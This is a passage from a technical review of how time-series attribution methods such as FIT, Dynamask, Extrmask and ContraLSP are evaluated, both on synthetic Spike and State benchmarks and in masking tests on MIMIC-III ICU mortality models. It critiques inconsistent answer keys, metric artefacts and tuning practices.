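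Two comparisons on State rank FIT and integrated gradients in opposite orders. Both can be correct, because researchers had changed which cells count as the right answer by the time of the second. When Tonekaboni and colleagues introduced FIT, it had an AUPRC of 0.171, compared with 0.041 for integrated gradients. In Enguehard's comparison three years later, integrated gradients had an AUP (precision averaged over all cut-offs) of 0.918, compared with 0.421 for FIT.

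### Spike: one correct cell in 240

Each Spike record has three features over 80 steps. The features vary independently, and each new value depends on the feature's recent values and on random inputs. Features 2 and 3 also have a linear trend. Each feature then has an even chance of receiving spikes at random steps, with the number of spikes drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The label is 0 until the first spike in feature 1 and 1 from then on, which makes that first spike the only correct cell. About 43% of records contain a spike in feature 1, since 0.5 × (1 − e⁻²) = 0.43.

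Tonekaboni and colleagues kept this task easy so that the network would learn the intended rule, and the network reached an AUC of 0.99. Their two occlusion methods had AUPRCs of 0.894 and 0.932, ahead of FIT at 0.866, integrated gradients at 0.671 and LIME at 0.010. LIME's AUROC, the chance that a correct cell outranks an incorrect one, was nonetheless 0.926. Leung and colleagues explain why AUROC is a poor measure here. If the correct cell ranks fourth among 240, AUROC is still 0.987, while AUPRC falls to 0.125.

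Gradient methods lost points because they highlighted every spike in feature 1, not only the first. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because once two spikes have occurred, either one is enough to show that the label should be 1, as with the two high lactates in the earlier example. The answer key includes only the first spike because it caused the label to change, but a network may also respond to later ones.

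### State and Switch-Feature

In the other two datasets, a hidden state determines which feature sets the label. The network receives the three features but not the state. The table gives the published parameters, with states labeled by letter and features numbered from 1.

| | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per record | 200 | 100 |
| Hidden states | A, B | A, B, C |
| Means of features 1, 2, 3 | A: 0.1, 1.6, 0.5; B: −0.1, −0.4, −1.5 | A: 0.8, −0.5, −0.2; B: 0, −1.0, 0; C: −0.2, −0.2, 0.8 |
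| Variance of each feature | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Values at neighbouring steps | Independent, given the states | Correlated, from a Gaussian process |
| Feature that sets the label | A: 2; B: 3 | A: 1; B: 2; C: 3 |
| Next state | A with probability 0.1, B with probability 0.9 | Same as now with probability 0.95 |

The label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), where *v* is the value of the relevant feature. Here are six steps of State, with invented draws and the relevant value in bold.

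| Step | State | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Probability of label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | **1.2** | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| 2 | A | −0.6 | **2.0** | 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | B | 0.3 | −0.9 | **−1.0** | 0.27 |
| 4 | B | −0.8 | 0.2 | **−2.1** | 0.11 |
| 5 | B | 0.7 | −0.5 | **−1.6** | 0.17 |
| 6 | A | 0.0 | **1.5** | 0.9 | 0.82 |

At step 3, for example, feature 3 has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of √0.8 = 0.89. A draw 0.56 standard deviations above the mean gives −1.0, so the program sets the label to 1 with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27.

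### A transition matrix that does not fit the results

Tonekaboni and colleagues describe transition probabilities for the State data that vary over time, but their appendix gives one fixed matrix with two identical rows. The next state is A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.9 whatever the current state, so the states in this "hidden Markov model" are independent draws. Crabbé and van der Schaar reprint the same matrix, as do Jang and colleagues.

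The reported scores suggest that the printed matrix did not generate the data. Under that matrix, the state would change at about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of steps, or 36 times in a record. If the correct cells are those where the state changes, they make up 36 of 600 cells, so a random ranking should have an AUPRC of about 0.06. In the original test, GradientSHAP ranked cells no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.486, but its AUPRC was only 0.024. That would fit about 14 changes per record. Either the states in the data lasted longer than the matrix implies, or the answer key was missing more than half of the changes.

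Switch-Feature has a smaller mismatch in the other direction. Its matrix implies about five changes per record and a chance-level AUPRC near 0.017, but the weakest methods scored about 0.03.

Anyone who rebuilds State from the printed description may therefore get different data, on which a crude explanation would score well. If the hidden state is B 90% of the time, an attribution that always gives feature 3 a score of 1 and every other feature 0 is right at 90% of steps. If every step has a correct cell, its AUP and AUR would both be about 0.90. Liu and colleagues report 0.90 and 0.81 for ContraLSP, the best overall result in their test on State. The crude attribution would score only 0.50 if the two states were equally common, so studies that use this data should report how often each state occurs.

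### Two answer keys

Tonekaboni and colleagues count a cell as correct only if it holds the relevant feature when the state changes. In the six steps above, this change key marks feature 3 at step 3 and feature 2 at step 6. Crabbé and van der Schaar say they replaced this key because exactly one feature is relevant at any given time. Their every-step key marks all six bold values. In a full record, it marks 200 of 600 cells, compared with about 14 for the change key.

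Later studies are less explicit about the answer key. Liu and colleagues still stress identifying important features during state transitions. But Jang and colleagues, who followed Liu's implementation of Switch-Feature, describe an answer key with one correct cell at every time step. Leung and colleagues kept the change key, so results on "State" in two papers can be scored against different answer keys.

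Suppose one attribution marks the relevant feature at every step and another marks it only when the state changes. They score as follows on the six-step record.

| Attribution | Change key: precision / recall | Every-step key: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant feature at every step | 0.33 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Relevant feature only at changes | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.33 |

Each attribution is perfect under one key and loses two thirds of its precision or recall under the other. FIT resembles the second attribution because it credits readings only for the latest shift in the prediction. Integrated gradients resembles the first because the relevant feature contributes to the prediction for as long as the state lasts. Tonekaboni and colleagues treated this persistent attribution as a failure to identify the important time.

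The two results for integrated gradients at the start of this section are not directly comparable because one is AUPRC and the other is AUP. But Crabbé and van der Schaar also calculated AUPRC under the every-step key, and integrated gradients scored 0.79, compared with 0.041 under the change key. Some of this increase comes from the chance level rising from about 0.02 to 0.33. Even so, integrated gradients went from well behind FIT to ahead of it, since FIT and every other method except Dynamask scored 0.70 or less under the every-step key.

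The keys correspond to different questions a doctor might ask. If an alarm has just gone off, the doctor wants to know what changed the predicted risk. On a morning round, the doctor may want to know why the risk has been high all night. An attribution can answer one of these questions well and the other badly, so a ranking of methods on State means little unless the reader knows which key was used.

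Tonekaboni and colleagues also ran a masking test on State, which seemed to confirm their ranking. Masking the cells with the highest FIT scores lowered the network's AUROC by 0.71, compared with 0.043 for integrated gradients. However, Leung and colleagues explain that the test replaces a masked reading and all later readings of that feature with the value from just before it. Masking one cell at a state change can therefore erase the relevant feature throughout the new state. A fall of 0.71 leaves an AUROC below 0.3, which is worse than guessing, so the network was probably following values copied from the wrong state as well as losing information.

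FIT's success under the change key depended on its generator. The original study compared the trained generator with two simple substitutes, repeating the previous value and using the mean, and its figures match those for Switch-Feature. FIT's AUPRC was 0.15 with the trained generator and 0.03 with either substitute, about the same as the weakest methods.

### Why FIT's precision is so low

Changing the key explains why FIT should lose recall, but not why its precision is low. An attribution that marks only state changes would have perfect precision under the every-step key, but FIT's AUP is between 0.42 and 0.48 in four studies, not far above the 0.33 expected from a random ranking.

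Part of the reason may be how AUP treats negative scores, which FIT can give, as the sodium example showed. After the usual rescaling to between 0 and 1, scores of −3, 0, 0 and 2 become 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 1. The two cells that had no effect now count as selected at every threshold up to 0.6, and precision over that range is close to chance. FIT's AUR of 0.55 to 0.61 is consistent with this explanation, because AUR is the mean rescaled score of the correct cells, and most of them would be near the middle of the scale.

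The same effect could explain why integrated gradients marked 87% of inputs as important at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 32% for Dynamask. Crabbé and van der Schaar, who report these figures, conclude that integrated gradients selects too many inputs. Yet its AUPRC, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked, was 0.79, fairly close to Dynamask's 0.85. Much of the difference in the percentages may come from where zero falls after rescaling. Taking absolute values before rescaling would put inputs with no effect back at 0.

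FIT's AUPRC was only 0.171 even under the change key. That is about seven times the chance level, but most of the cells FIT ranked highly were wrong.

### The same test with different numbers

Four studies report AUP and AUR on State for one-layer GRU networks. Each uses the every-step key or follows the version of the data that introduced it. The table gives AUP first and AUR second.

| Method | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Enguehard | Liu and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
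|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.39 | 0.90 / 0.30 | 0.88 / 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.49 / 0.50 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.95 / 0.32 | 0.94 / 0.33 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57 / 0.20 | 0.92 / 0.45 | 0.93 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.36 |
| FIT | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.48 / 0.61 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 / 0.70 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.36 / 0.79 | 0.34 / 0.51 |
| Extrmask | – | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.56 / 0.01 |

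Enguehard attributes some of the differences between the first two columns to errors in Crabbé and van der Schaar's original code, and cites three entries in its public issue list. He does not say in the paper which error affected which method. In his rerun, integrated gradients moved from an AUP of 0.56 and an AUR of 0.78 to 0.918 and 0.454, almost exactly matching DeepLIFT's scores. The match makes the new figures more believable, because both methods divide up the difference between the outputs for a record and a baseline, and there is no obvious reason for their AURs to differ as much as 0.78 and 0.20. Later studies also support his finding that gradient methods, LIME and occlusion have high precision.

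Crabbé and van der Schaar found that Dynamask had the highest precision (AUP) of nine methods, but in Enguehard's rerun, six of the older methods beat it on this measure.

Dynamask's AUP fell to about a third in the two most recent studies. A third of the cells are correct, so its masks were hardly more precise than random ones. None of the studies explains this drop.

Extrmask's AUR differs most between papers. It was 0.781 in Enguehard's own paper and 0.77 in Liu and colleagues' rerun, but 0.012 in Jang and colleagues' test, where the masks highlighted almost none of the correct cells. Jang and colleagues do not comment on the cause.

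For occlusion, LIME, DeepLIFT and FIT, the last two columns differ by no more than 0.03. A different answer key, a different measure or a very different network would probably have changed these figures too, so the problem seems to lie in how the study fitted its masks. Extrmask worked well on Switch-Feature in the same study, with an AUR of 0.745 compared with 0.65 in Liu and colleagues' test, so the software was not broken in general.

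The penalty weights could plausibly explain the low AUR. In Enguehard's experiments on State, described earlier, a tenfold change in either weight could make AUR collapse, so settings that suit another dataset could empty the mask on this one. But none of the combinations he published gives both an AUP near 0.56 and an AUR near 0.01, so this remains a guess. Until someone finds the cause, the AUR of 0.012 is better evidence that Extrmask is hard to tune than that it cannot explain this kind of model.

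### Delayed effects and tied scores

In State and Switch-Feature, the label at each step depends on a value at that same step. Leung and colleagues added a variant of Spike in which the label changes two steps after the first spike, but the correct cell is still the spike. The table gives AUPRC.

| Method | Spike, Tonekaboni and colleagues | Spike, Leung and colleagues | Delayed Spike, Leung and colleagues |
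|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.894 | 0.187 | 0.005 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| FIT | 0.866 | 0.803 | 0.002 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.520 | 0.887 | 0.883 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.671 | 0.378 | 0.421 |
| Dynamask | – | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| WinIT | – | 1.000 | 0.996 |

FIT failed when the prediction's response to a spike was delayed by two steps. It gave the correct cell an average rank of 1.02 on Spike but about 168 out of 240 on Delayed Spike, because it measures only immediate effects and the prediction has not yet changed when the spike arrives. Both occlusion methods also failed, while the gradient methods' results hardly changed, since a gradient can link a late prediction to an early reading.

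WinIT succeeds partly because the delay of two steps fits within its window of ten. When Leung and colleagues varied the window, performance rose until the window covered three steps, the current one and the two before it, and then levelled off. WinIT would still miss an effect whose delay is longer than the window. In intensive care, where an early reading might matter only a day later, the user would have to choose the window without knowing the delay.

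The two Spike columns also differ. Plain occlusion scored 0.894 in the first study and 0.187 in the second, where its standard deviation over five repetitions was 0.332. It evidently found the spike in some runs and missed it in others, even though the task was chosen for its simplicity.

Dynamask's masks contain many identical values, so its results depend on how the evaluation program handles ties. The precision-recall curve has few points, and the program has to fill the gaps between them. Suppose a record has 600 cells, 14 of them correct, and a mask gives 200 cells a score of 1, including all 14. Selecting these 200 cells gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.07. The area under the curve is 0.54 if the program draws a straight line to that point from a precision of 1 at zero recall, and 0.07 if it doesn't interpolate.

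Leung and colleagues found this effect on State, using the change key. Dynamask led with an AUPRC of 0.278 with linear interpolation but dropped to 0.038 without it. WinIT stayed at 0.26, and FIT fell from 0.23 to 0.194. Dynamask's 0.503 on Spike looks like the same artefact, because the area under a straight line from 1 down to almost 0 is about a half. Its average rank there was a perfect 1.0 only because the calculation gave every tied cell the best rank in its group.

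### The hidden state and the hospital record

Both keys describe how the program generated the labels, and even a perfect model would use other cells. The model has to infer the state from the features, and in State the means of features 2 and 3 both differ by 2 between A and B. At step 5 in the example, the values are 0.7, −0.5 and −1.6. If both states are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives state A a probability of about 0.5%, and the best prediction is 0.17. If feature 2 were 1.5 instead, state A would have a probability of 42%, and the best prediction would be

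0.42 × 0.82 + 0.58 × 0.17 = 0.44

The answer key marks feature 2 as irrelevant at this step, yet changing it alone raises the best prediction from 0.17 to 0.44. An attribution that gave feature 2 some credit would be faithful but would score lower on precision. Neighbouring steps can also matter if states persist, because they help identify the current state.

Similarly, an intensive-care model may use several readings together to recognise a condition such as septic shock, which affects what the other readings mean. State and Switch-Feature help test whether an attribution adapts when such a condition begins or ends. Switch-Feature is more realistic because its values change gradually, as vital signs often do. Its states also last about 20 steps on average, which suits methods that smooth their masks over time.

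The hospital data are much harder in other ways. They have about 30 features instead of three, some of which move together, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, whereas the features in State are almost uncorrelated within each state. The synthetic labels depend on one value at a time, so no test here requires a method to find two readings that matter only in combination. The synthetic models predict at every step, while many mortality models make one prediction from the whole 48 hours. Every value in the three synthetic datasets is a fresh measurement, never a laboratory result copied forward for twelve hours or a constant in place of a test that nobody ordered.

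## Masking tests on ICU mortality prediction

Real patients' records contain no planted cells, so researchers usually judge attributions for hospital data with a masking test. Five papers published between 2020 and 2024 report results from this test on the same task, predicting death among intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III. This public database covers about 40,000 patients at one Boston hospital.

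In each paper, the newest method scored best. But masking the inputs that older methods marked as important often changed the predictions so little that those methods' scores are hard to tell from zero. Much of this weak effect comes from the way the test works, so a low score is weak evidence that a method's attributions are wrong.

### The patients and their readings

Tonekaboni and colleagues set up the task using adult admissions. They removed patients who had no readings for at least one feature during the 48 hours, which left 22,988 admissions. They used 65% of these for training, 15% for validation and 20%, or about 4,600, for testing.

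Each record has eight vital signs, twenty laboratory results and four fixed facts: age, gender, ethnicity and whether this is the patient's first stay in intensive care. These add up to 32 features, but Crabbé and van der Schaar report 31, as do Liu and colleagues. With 31 features, the grid has 48 × 31 = 1,488 cells. The fixed facts need a value in every row, so age presumably appears 48 times.

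The papers also differ in how they describe filling gaps in the data. Tonekaboni and colleagues carry the last laboratory result forward but fill missing vital signs with the mean. Enguehard describes carrying the previous value forward for every feature and using a standard value when there is no previous one.

The papers also describe the outcome differently. Tonekaboni and colleagues predict death within the next 48 hours, while Enguehard predicts death in hospital, as do Liu and colleagues. A patient who dies in hospital on the tenth day counts as a death only under the second definition. However, Liu and colleagues say they processed the data the same way as Tonekaboni and colleagues, and they have the same 22,988 admissions, so the two descriptions may refer to one set of labels. None of the five papers gives the share of patients who die, although this share limits how much some of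 the measures can change.

The model is a one-layer GRU network, with 150 units in the first study and 200 in the others. It predicts moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.79 for Tonekaboni and colleagues and 0.81 for Leung and colleagues.

### From the attribution to the masked record

From 2021 onwards, the usual procedure had five steps:

1. Train the network and then leave it unchanged.
2. Calculate an attribution for each test patient. For a batch of 200 patients, this took Tonekaboni and colleagues 5 seconds with DeepLIFT and 353 seconds with FIT.
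3. Rank the patient's cells by score and select a share of them from the top. The papers plot results for 10% to 60% of cells, and their tables use 20%, which is 298 of 1,488 cells.
4. Replace each selected cell with the patient's own average for that feature over the 48 hours, or with zero, which is the average across all patients.
5. Run the network on the altered record and compare its output with the original one.

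The tests by Tonekaboni and colleagues and by Leung and colleagues select and replace cells in another way, described with their results below.

### Four measures for one patient

Suppose the model gives a patient a 0.80 probability of death, so its predicted class is death. The table shows invented outputs for two altered versions of the record.

| Record | Probability of death |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 |
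| Top 20% of cells replaced | 0.62 |
| Only the top 20% of cells kept | 0.74 |

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked cells are replaced:

comprehensiveness = 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18

Sufficiency is the fall when only those cells are kept and all the others are replaced:

sufficiency = 0.80 − 0.74 = 0.06

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's prediction depends on the selected cells, and low sufficiency, because those cells alone are nearly enough to reproduce it. Enguehard adapted both measures from a benchmark for language models.

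Cross-entropy also measures how far the prediction has moved, but on a logarithmic scale that penalises confident reversals heavily. In Crabbé and van der Schaar's definition, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model now gives to its original class:

cross-entropy = −ln 0.62 = 0.48

A higher cross-entropy is better. This patient's cross-entropy was already −ln 0.80 = 0.22 before any masking, so the measure doesn't start from zero. The documentation of time_interpret, the software library that Enguehard released with his method, describes a cross-entropy between the two outputs. If this weights both classes by their original probabilities, the patient's value is 0.50 before masking and 0.58 after.

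Accuracy after masking is the share of patients whose predicted class stays the same, using a threshold of 0.5. This patient's probability of death is still above 0.5, so the prediction counts as unchanged. Lower accuracy is better because it means masking reversed more predictions.

### Accuracy compares the model with itself

Crabbé and van der Schaar, who introduced accuracy as a measure for this test, define it as the share of patients whose predicted class is the same before and after masking. Their formula does not include the true outcome. The time_interpret documentation cites their paper for its accuracy function, which has no separate input for true outcomes. Readers may still take "accuracy" to mean agreement with what happened to the patients, and the wording in some of the papers encourages this reading. Enguehard, for example, writes that lower accuracy means that masking removed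 features needed for accurate predictions.

The published figures also suggest that accuracy is measured against the network's predictions on complete records, rather than against patient outcomes. For several methods, accuracy is still about 0.99 after masking a fifth of the record. A network with an AUROC of 0.8 could hardly classify 99% of patients correctly, even with complete records, unless almost nobody died. An accuracy of 0.99 therefore means that masking changed the predicted class of one patient in a hundred.

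This is the right comparison for testing faithfulness, because an attribution should explain the model's prediction whether or not the prediction was correct.

### FIT and WinIT: drops in AUROC

The earliest tests used the true outcomes. Tonekaboni and colleagues masked the highest-ranked readings and measured how far the model's AUROC fell. In one version, they masked the readings whose scores were in the top 5% of all scores. In the other, they masked each patient's top 50 readings, but only for patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85 during the stay. Leung and colleagues repeated both versions but do not mention selecting patients by change in risk.

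| Drop in AUROC | Tonekaboni: top 5% | Tonekaboni: top 50, selected patients | Leung: top 5% | Leung: top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.023 | 0.068 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.036 | 0.065 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.025 | 0.021 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.087 | – | – |
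| RETAIN | 0.020 | 0.032 | – | – |
| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.066 | 0.073 |
| Dynamask | – | – | 0.068 | 0.082 |
| WinIT | – | – | 0.098 | 0.099 |

FIT led in the first study, but on the top 5% its lead over DeepLIFT was 0.001, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.004. Its clear advantage came from the second version of the test. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose patients with large changes in risk so that the masked readings would have substantial scores. This choice also suits FIT because it leaves out patients whose risk stays high throughout. FIT scores only shifts in the prediction, and there are few to score in such patients.

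DeepLIFT almost tied with FIT in the first study, but its drop was less than half of FIT's in the second. Both studies used the same data and type of network, so the ranking seems to depend on training or software details that neither paper identifies.

A more basic weakness of the drop in AUROC as a test of faithfulness is that it can penalize a correct attribution. Suppose a patient survived, but the model predicted a 0.7 risk of death because of one high lactate value. A faithful attribution ranks this value first. Masking it lowers the predicted risk to 0.2, which improves the model's ranking of patients, so AUROC rises and the attribution scores worse. AUROC also depends only on the order of the patients, so it would not change if masking halved everyone's risk. For this reason, Leung and colleagues also report the average absolute change in the prediction. By this measure, WinIT's lead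 over Dynamask on the top 50 readings nearly disappears, with WinIT at 0.079 and Dynamask at 0.076, each with a standard deviation of 0.004.

### How many cells a masked reading erases

As in the masking test on State, both studies replace a masked reading and all later readings of that feature with the previous value. Masking one lactate value at hour 6 overwrites 43 cells, while masking one at hour 46 overwrites three. Masking fifty top-ranked readings can therefore erase a large part of one patient's record and very little of another's. Leung and colleagues point out that this unfairly favors methods that flag early hours. Integrated gradients, by contrast, tends to flag late hours.

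They tried two alternatives. The first stops overwriting once the real value has moved more than one standard deviation from the first masked reading. The second applies the same rule but continues down the ranking until it has masked a fixed number of cells, so that every method removes about the same amount. WinIT remained ahead under all three rules, though its drop on the top 50 readings was 0.076 with the first alternative instead of 0.099. Gradient methods ranked differently relative to occlusion and FIT once the overwriting no longer ran to the end of the record, so their low scores in the table are partly a product of the masking rule.

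### Dynamask, Extrmask and ContraLSP: replacement by the patient's average

Crabbé and van der Schaar changed the test in 2021. They replaced only the selected cells, using each patient's average over time, and compared the new prediction with the original one. In their published curves, masking the cells Dynamask selected changed the predictions most. They also noted that accuracy stayed high, which meant the masking rarely reversed a prediction.

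Dynamask had an advantage in this comparison because, unlike integrated gradients and LIME, it optimised nearly the same quantity that the test measured when it produced its deletion masks for the hospital data, and it used a similar replacement value. Its success shows that the optimisation worked, but is weaker evidence of how well the masks would do on a different test.

Enguehard added comprehensiveness and sufficiency in 2023, and Liu and colleagues repeated his test in 2024. The table gives their results for masking 20% of cells by replacing them with the patient's average. Comprehensiveness is in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five runs.

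| Method | Enguehard: accuracy | Enguehard: comprehensiveness | Liu: accuracy | Liu: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature occlusion | 0.988 | −0.19 ± 0.1 | 0.988 | −0.23 ± 0.06 |
| Augmented occlusion | 0.989 | 0.05 ± 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.01 ± 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.988 | 0.02 ± 0.2 | 0.988 | −0.08 ± 0.15 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.987 | −0.22 ± 0.1 | 0.987 | −0.22 ± 0.06 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.988 | −0.04 ± 0.1 | 0.987 | −0.12 ± 0.14 |
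| LIME | 0.996 | −0.07 ± 0.1 | 0.997 | −0.03 ± 0.05 |
| RETAIN | 0.989 | −0.38 ± 0.1 | 0.988 | −0.43 ± 0.10 |
| FIT | – | – | 0.996 | 0.38 ± 0.07 |
| Dynamask | 0.990 | 0.02 ± 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.35 ± 0.06 |
| Extrmask | 0.981 | 1.53 ± 0.4 | 0.982 | 1.54 ± 0.40 |
| ContraLSP | – | – | 0.980 | 2.39 ± 0.18 |

Accuracy in Enguehard's test ranges only from 0.981 to 0.996. On a test set of 4,600 patients, the difference between Dynamask (0.990) and integrated gradients (0.988) would be about nine patients. Most of the older methods have a comprehensiveness within one or two standard deviations of zero. Five of the eight are below zero, so replacing the fifth of the record they rated most important made the model slightly more confident on average.

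Extrmask and ContraLSP did better than this by more than chance would explain. But even ContraLSP's masking lowered the predicted class's probability by only 2.4 percentage points on average, and it reversed one prediction in fifty.

The two studies agree closely on most of the older methods, but Liu and colleagues based their implementations partly on Enguehard's library, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than independent implementations would provide. The exception is Dynamask, which scored 0.02 in one study and 0.35 in the other. Enguehard describes Dynamask as training masks for preservation, so his rerun may not have used the deletion masks from Crabbé and van der Schaar's hospital experiment.

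When zeros replace the masked cells, the leading methods pull much further ahead. Extrmask's comprehensiveness rises to 10.9 percentage points and ContraLSP's to 17.4, while accuracy falls to 0.943 and 0.928. Most older methods stay within about one percentage point of zero. Liu and colleagues report that ContraLSP beats Extrmask on every comparison (four measures, each with two replacement values) except sufficiency with zeros. Some of those seven gaps are small. With average replacement, for example, the accuracies of 0.980 and 0.982 differ by less than one standard deviation.

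### Slowly changing readings

As Enguehard pointed out, the patient's average is often almost the same as the reading it replaces. Suppose systolic blood pressure averages 120 across all patients, with a standard deviation of 20, and one patient's pressure stays between 84 and 90 for two days, averaging 87. In the rescaled data, a reading of 85 becomes −1.75 and the patient's average becomes −1.65. Replacing the reading with that average changes it by only 0.1, so the masked data still show dangerously low blood pressure. Replacing it with zero, the average across all patients, would change it by 1.75.

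Replacing a feature with its average changes nothing if the feature is the same in every row, as age is here and lactate was in the earlier Dynamask example. An attribution that correctly ranks age first would therefore use 48 of its 298 masked cells without affecting the output.

This version of the test therefore measures whether the model depends on a reading's departure from the patient's own average. It can't detect dependence on a level that is abnormal throughout. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline does assign importance to such levels, so its comprehensiveness of 0.02 percentage points may partly result from this mismatch between the method and the test.

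### Rare predictions of death

The averages also combine two groups of very unequal size. Suppose a model predicts death for 60 of 1,000 patients and survival for the other 940. An explanation method ranks the most alarming readings first, and masking them lowers the predicted probability of death by 15 percentage points for each patient in the first group and by one point for each patient in the second.

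For a patient whom the model expects to survive, a lower probability of death is a higher probability of the predicted class, which counts as negative comprehensiveness. The average is

(60 × 15 − 940 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.04 percentage points

This equals the figure for DeepLIFT in Enguehard's table. A result near zero could therefore come from a method that finds nothing or from one that identifies the reasons for predicted deaths quite well, and the published averages are not enough to tell which.

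Accuracy has the same problem. If masking only makes patients look healthier, it can reverse only the 60 predictions of death, so accuracy cannot fall below 0.94. An accuracy of 0.99 would mean that masking reversed ten of them, or one in six. Separate figures for the two groups would answer the question, but the tables give only combined ones.

The large values for zero replacement probably come mostly from the bigger group, the patients predicted to survive. If the model predicted death for fewer than a tenth of patients, eliminating their risk entirely could not lower the predicted class's probability by an average of 17.4 percentage points across all patients. In that case, ContraLSP's masking must also have made many expected survivors look sicker. This can happen because a zero replaces a better-than-average reading with an average one.

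Cross-entropy is also hard to interpret, because the papers do not report its value with no masking. The older methods score between 0.092 and 0.099 with average replacement. The unmasked value may be close to the 0.087 or 0.088 that Liu and colleagues' poorly tuned masks scored, since those masks reversed only 0.3% to 0.4% of predictions. If so, about nine tenths of each older method's score does not come from its attribution.

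Sufficiency can also be misleading when it is negative. It is 0 when the selected cells reproduce the original prediction perfectly, but the papers treat lower values as better without limit, so ContraLSP's −1.8 percentage points counts as an improvement on 0. A negative value means that the model became more confident after losing 80% of its input. For an expected survivor, this can happen simply because the replacement removes signs of illness, which is not a good reason to prefer an explanation.

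### Settings chosen with the test's own measures

Extrmask and ContraLSP both depend on penalty weights, and the choice of weights can matter more than the choice of method. Liu and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights for ContraLSP on the hospital data and compared them by accuracy and cross-entropy after masking, two of the four measures they then used to compare ContraLSP with other methods. For the other methods, they kept the settings in the published code.

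The chosen combination gave an accuracy of 0.980 and a cross-entropy of 0.127. Raising the penalty on keeping cells from 0.005 to 1 increased accuracy to 0.996 and lowered cross-entropy to 0.087. That accuracy was worse than every older method's except LIME's and FIT's, and the cross-entropy was worse than all of theirs. Someone applying ContraLSP to a new dataset without such a search could get masks that score at either end of this range.

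Enguehard's own search over the weights of Extrmask shows a further danger. He measured the effect of replacing the top 20% of cells with zeros. The table compares two settings with results for the synthetic State data, where a third of the cells are correct.

| Extrmask weights | Hospital data: accuracy | Hospital data: cross-entropy | State: AUP | State: AUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 1 | 0.947 | 0.284 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
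| λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 10 | 0.857 | 0.540 | 0.48 | 0.90 |

With the second setting, Extrmask reversed 14% of predictions, twice as many as ContraLSP did in the later comparison, and it would have beaten ContraLSP on both accuracy and cross-entropy. But on State, where the relevant cells are known, the same setting selected so many irrelevant cells that its precision was not far above chance. The best weights may differ between the two datasets, since the records and the models are so different. Still, someone who tuned Extrmask only by masking hospital records would have no warning that it could select so many irrelevant cells. Enguehard advises careful evaluation at low values of λ₁.

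Enguehard's mask trained for deletion did surprisingly badly on this deletion test. Its comprehensiveness was −2.5 percentage points when removed values were replaced with zeros, compared with 10.9 for the version trained for preservation. This is probably because it was trained to move predictions towards the model's output for an all-zero record. Such a record describes an average patient, whom the model presumably expects to survive. For most patients, moving the prediction towards this output makes the model more certain of survival, which counts as a failure in this test.

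### The last twelve hours

One result from the hospital data is large enough to hold despite these problems. Enguehard averaged Extrmask's scores over all features for patients predicted to die, and found that importance rose towards the end of the 48 hours. He then checked this without using the attribution to choose which cells to mask, by masking these patients' records hour by hour, from the beginning in one test and from the end in the other. Masking early hours hardly changed the predictions, but masking the last 12 turned every prediction of death into one of survival.

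The last 12 hours make up a quarter of the grid (372 of 1,488 cells), so this mask is only slightly larger than the ones in the tables. Enguehard looked only at predicted deaths, so hundreds of predicted survivors did not obscure the reversals.

He concludes that the model relies on a patient's latest measurements rather than on how the patient's condition developed. Masking the end of the record alone cannot show this, since it also removes the end of any trend. Masking the early hours gives better evidence, since this disrupts long trends too and had little effect. The model could still be responding to changes within the last few hours.

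Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that Dynamask assigns most importance to late hours. They attribute this to the network's short memory and to its task of predicting the outcome after hour 48. The finding therefore applies to this kind of network, and the first day may still contain medical information that another model could use.

It also changes how to judge methods that favour late hours. Leung and colleagues found that gradient methods mostly select recent readings for masking, and suggest vanishing gradients as the likely cause. But if the final prediction depends on the last 12 hours, an attribution that highlights those hours is correct, even if it misses smaller effects from earlier ones. The rule that overwrites each masked feature until the end of the record penalises an attribution for correctly highlighting late hours.

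A ranking that puts the latest hours first would be a useful baseline for all of these methods. It needs no access to the model and would give every patient the same saliency map, but it might still do very well on predicted deaths. None of the five papers includes it in its tables, so it is unclear how much of the leading methods' success comes from choosing the right readings rather than just late ones.

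## Experiments on the masking test itself: replacement values and cancelling effects

The settings of a masking test can determine which attribution method performs best. Researchers have to choose what to put in a masked cell, how many neighbouring hours to mask with it, and whether to measure the effect of the masked cells together or one at a time. The way they sort the cells also matters. Jang and colleagues used integrated gradients to choose which tenth of each hospital record to mask. With the same scores, masking reversed 2.6% of the mortality model's predictions when they sorted the cells by score size, ignoring the plus and minus signs, and 14.5% when they kept the signs.

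### Four ways to fill a masked cell

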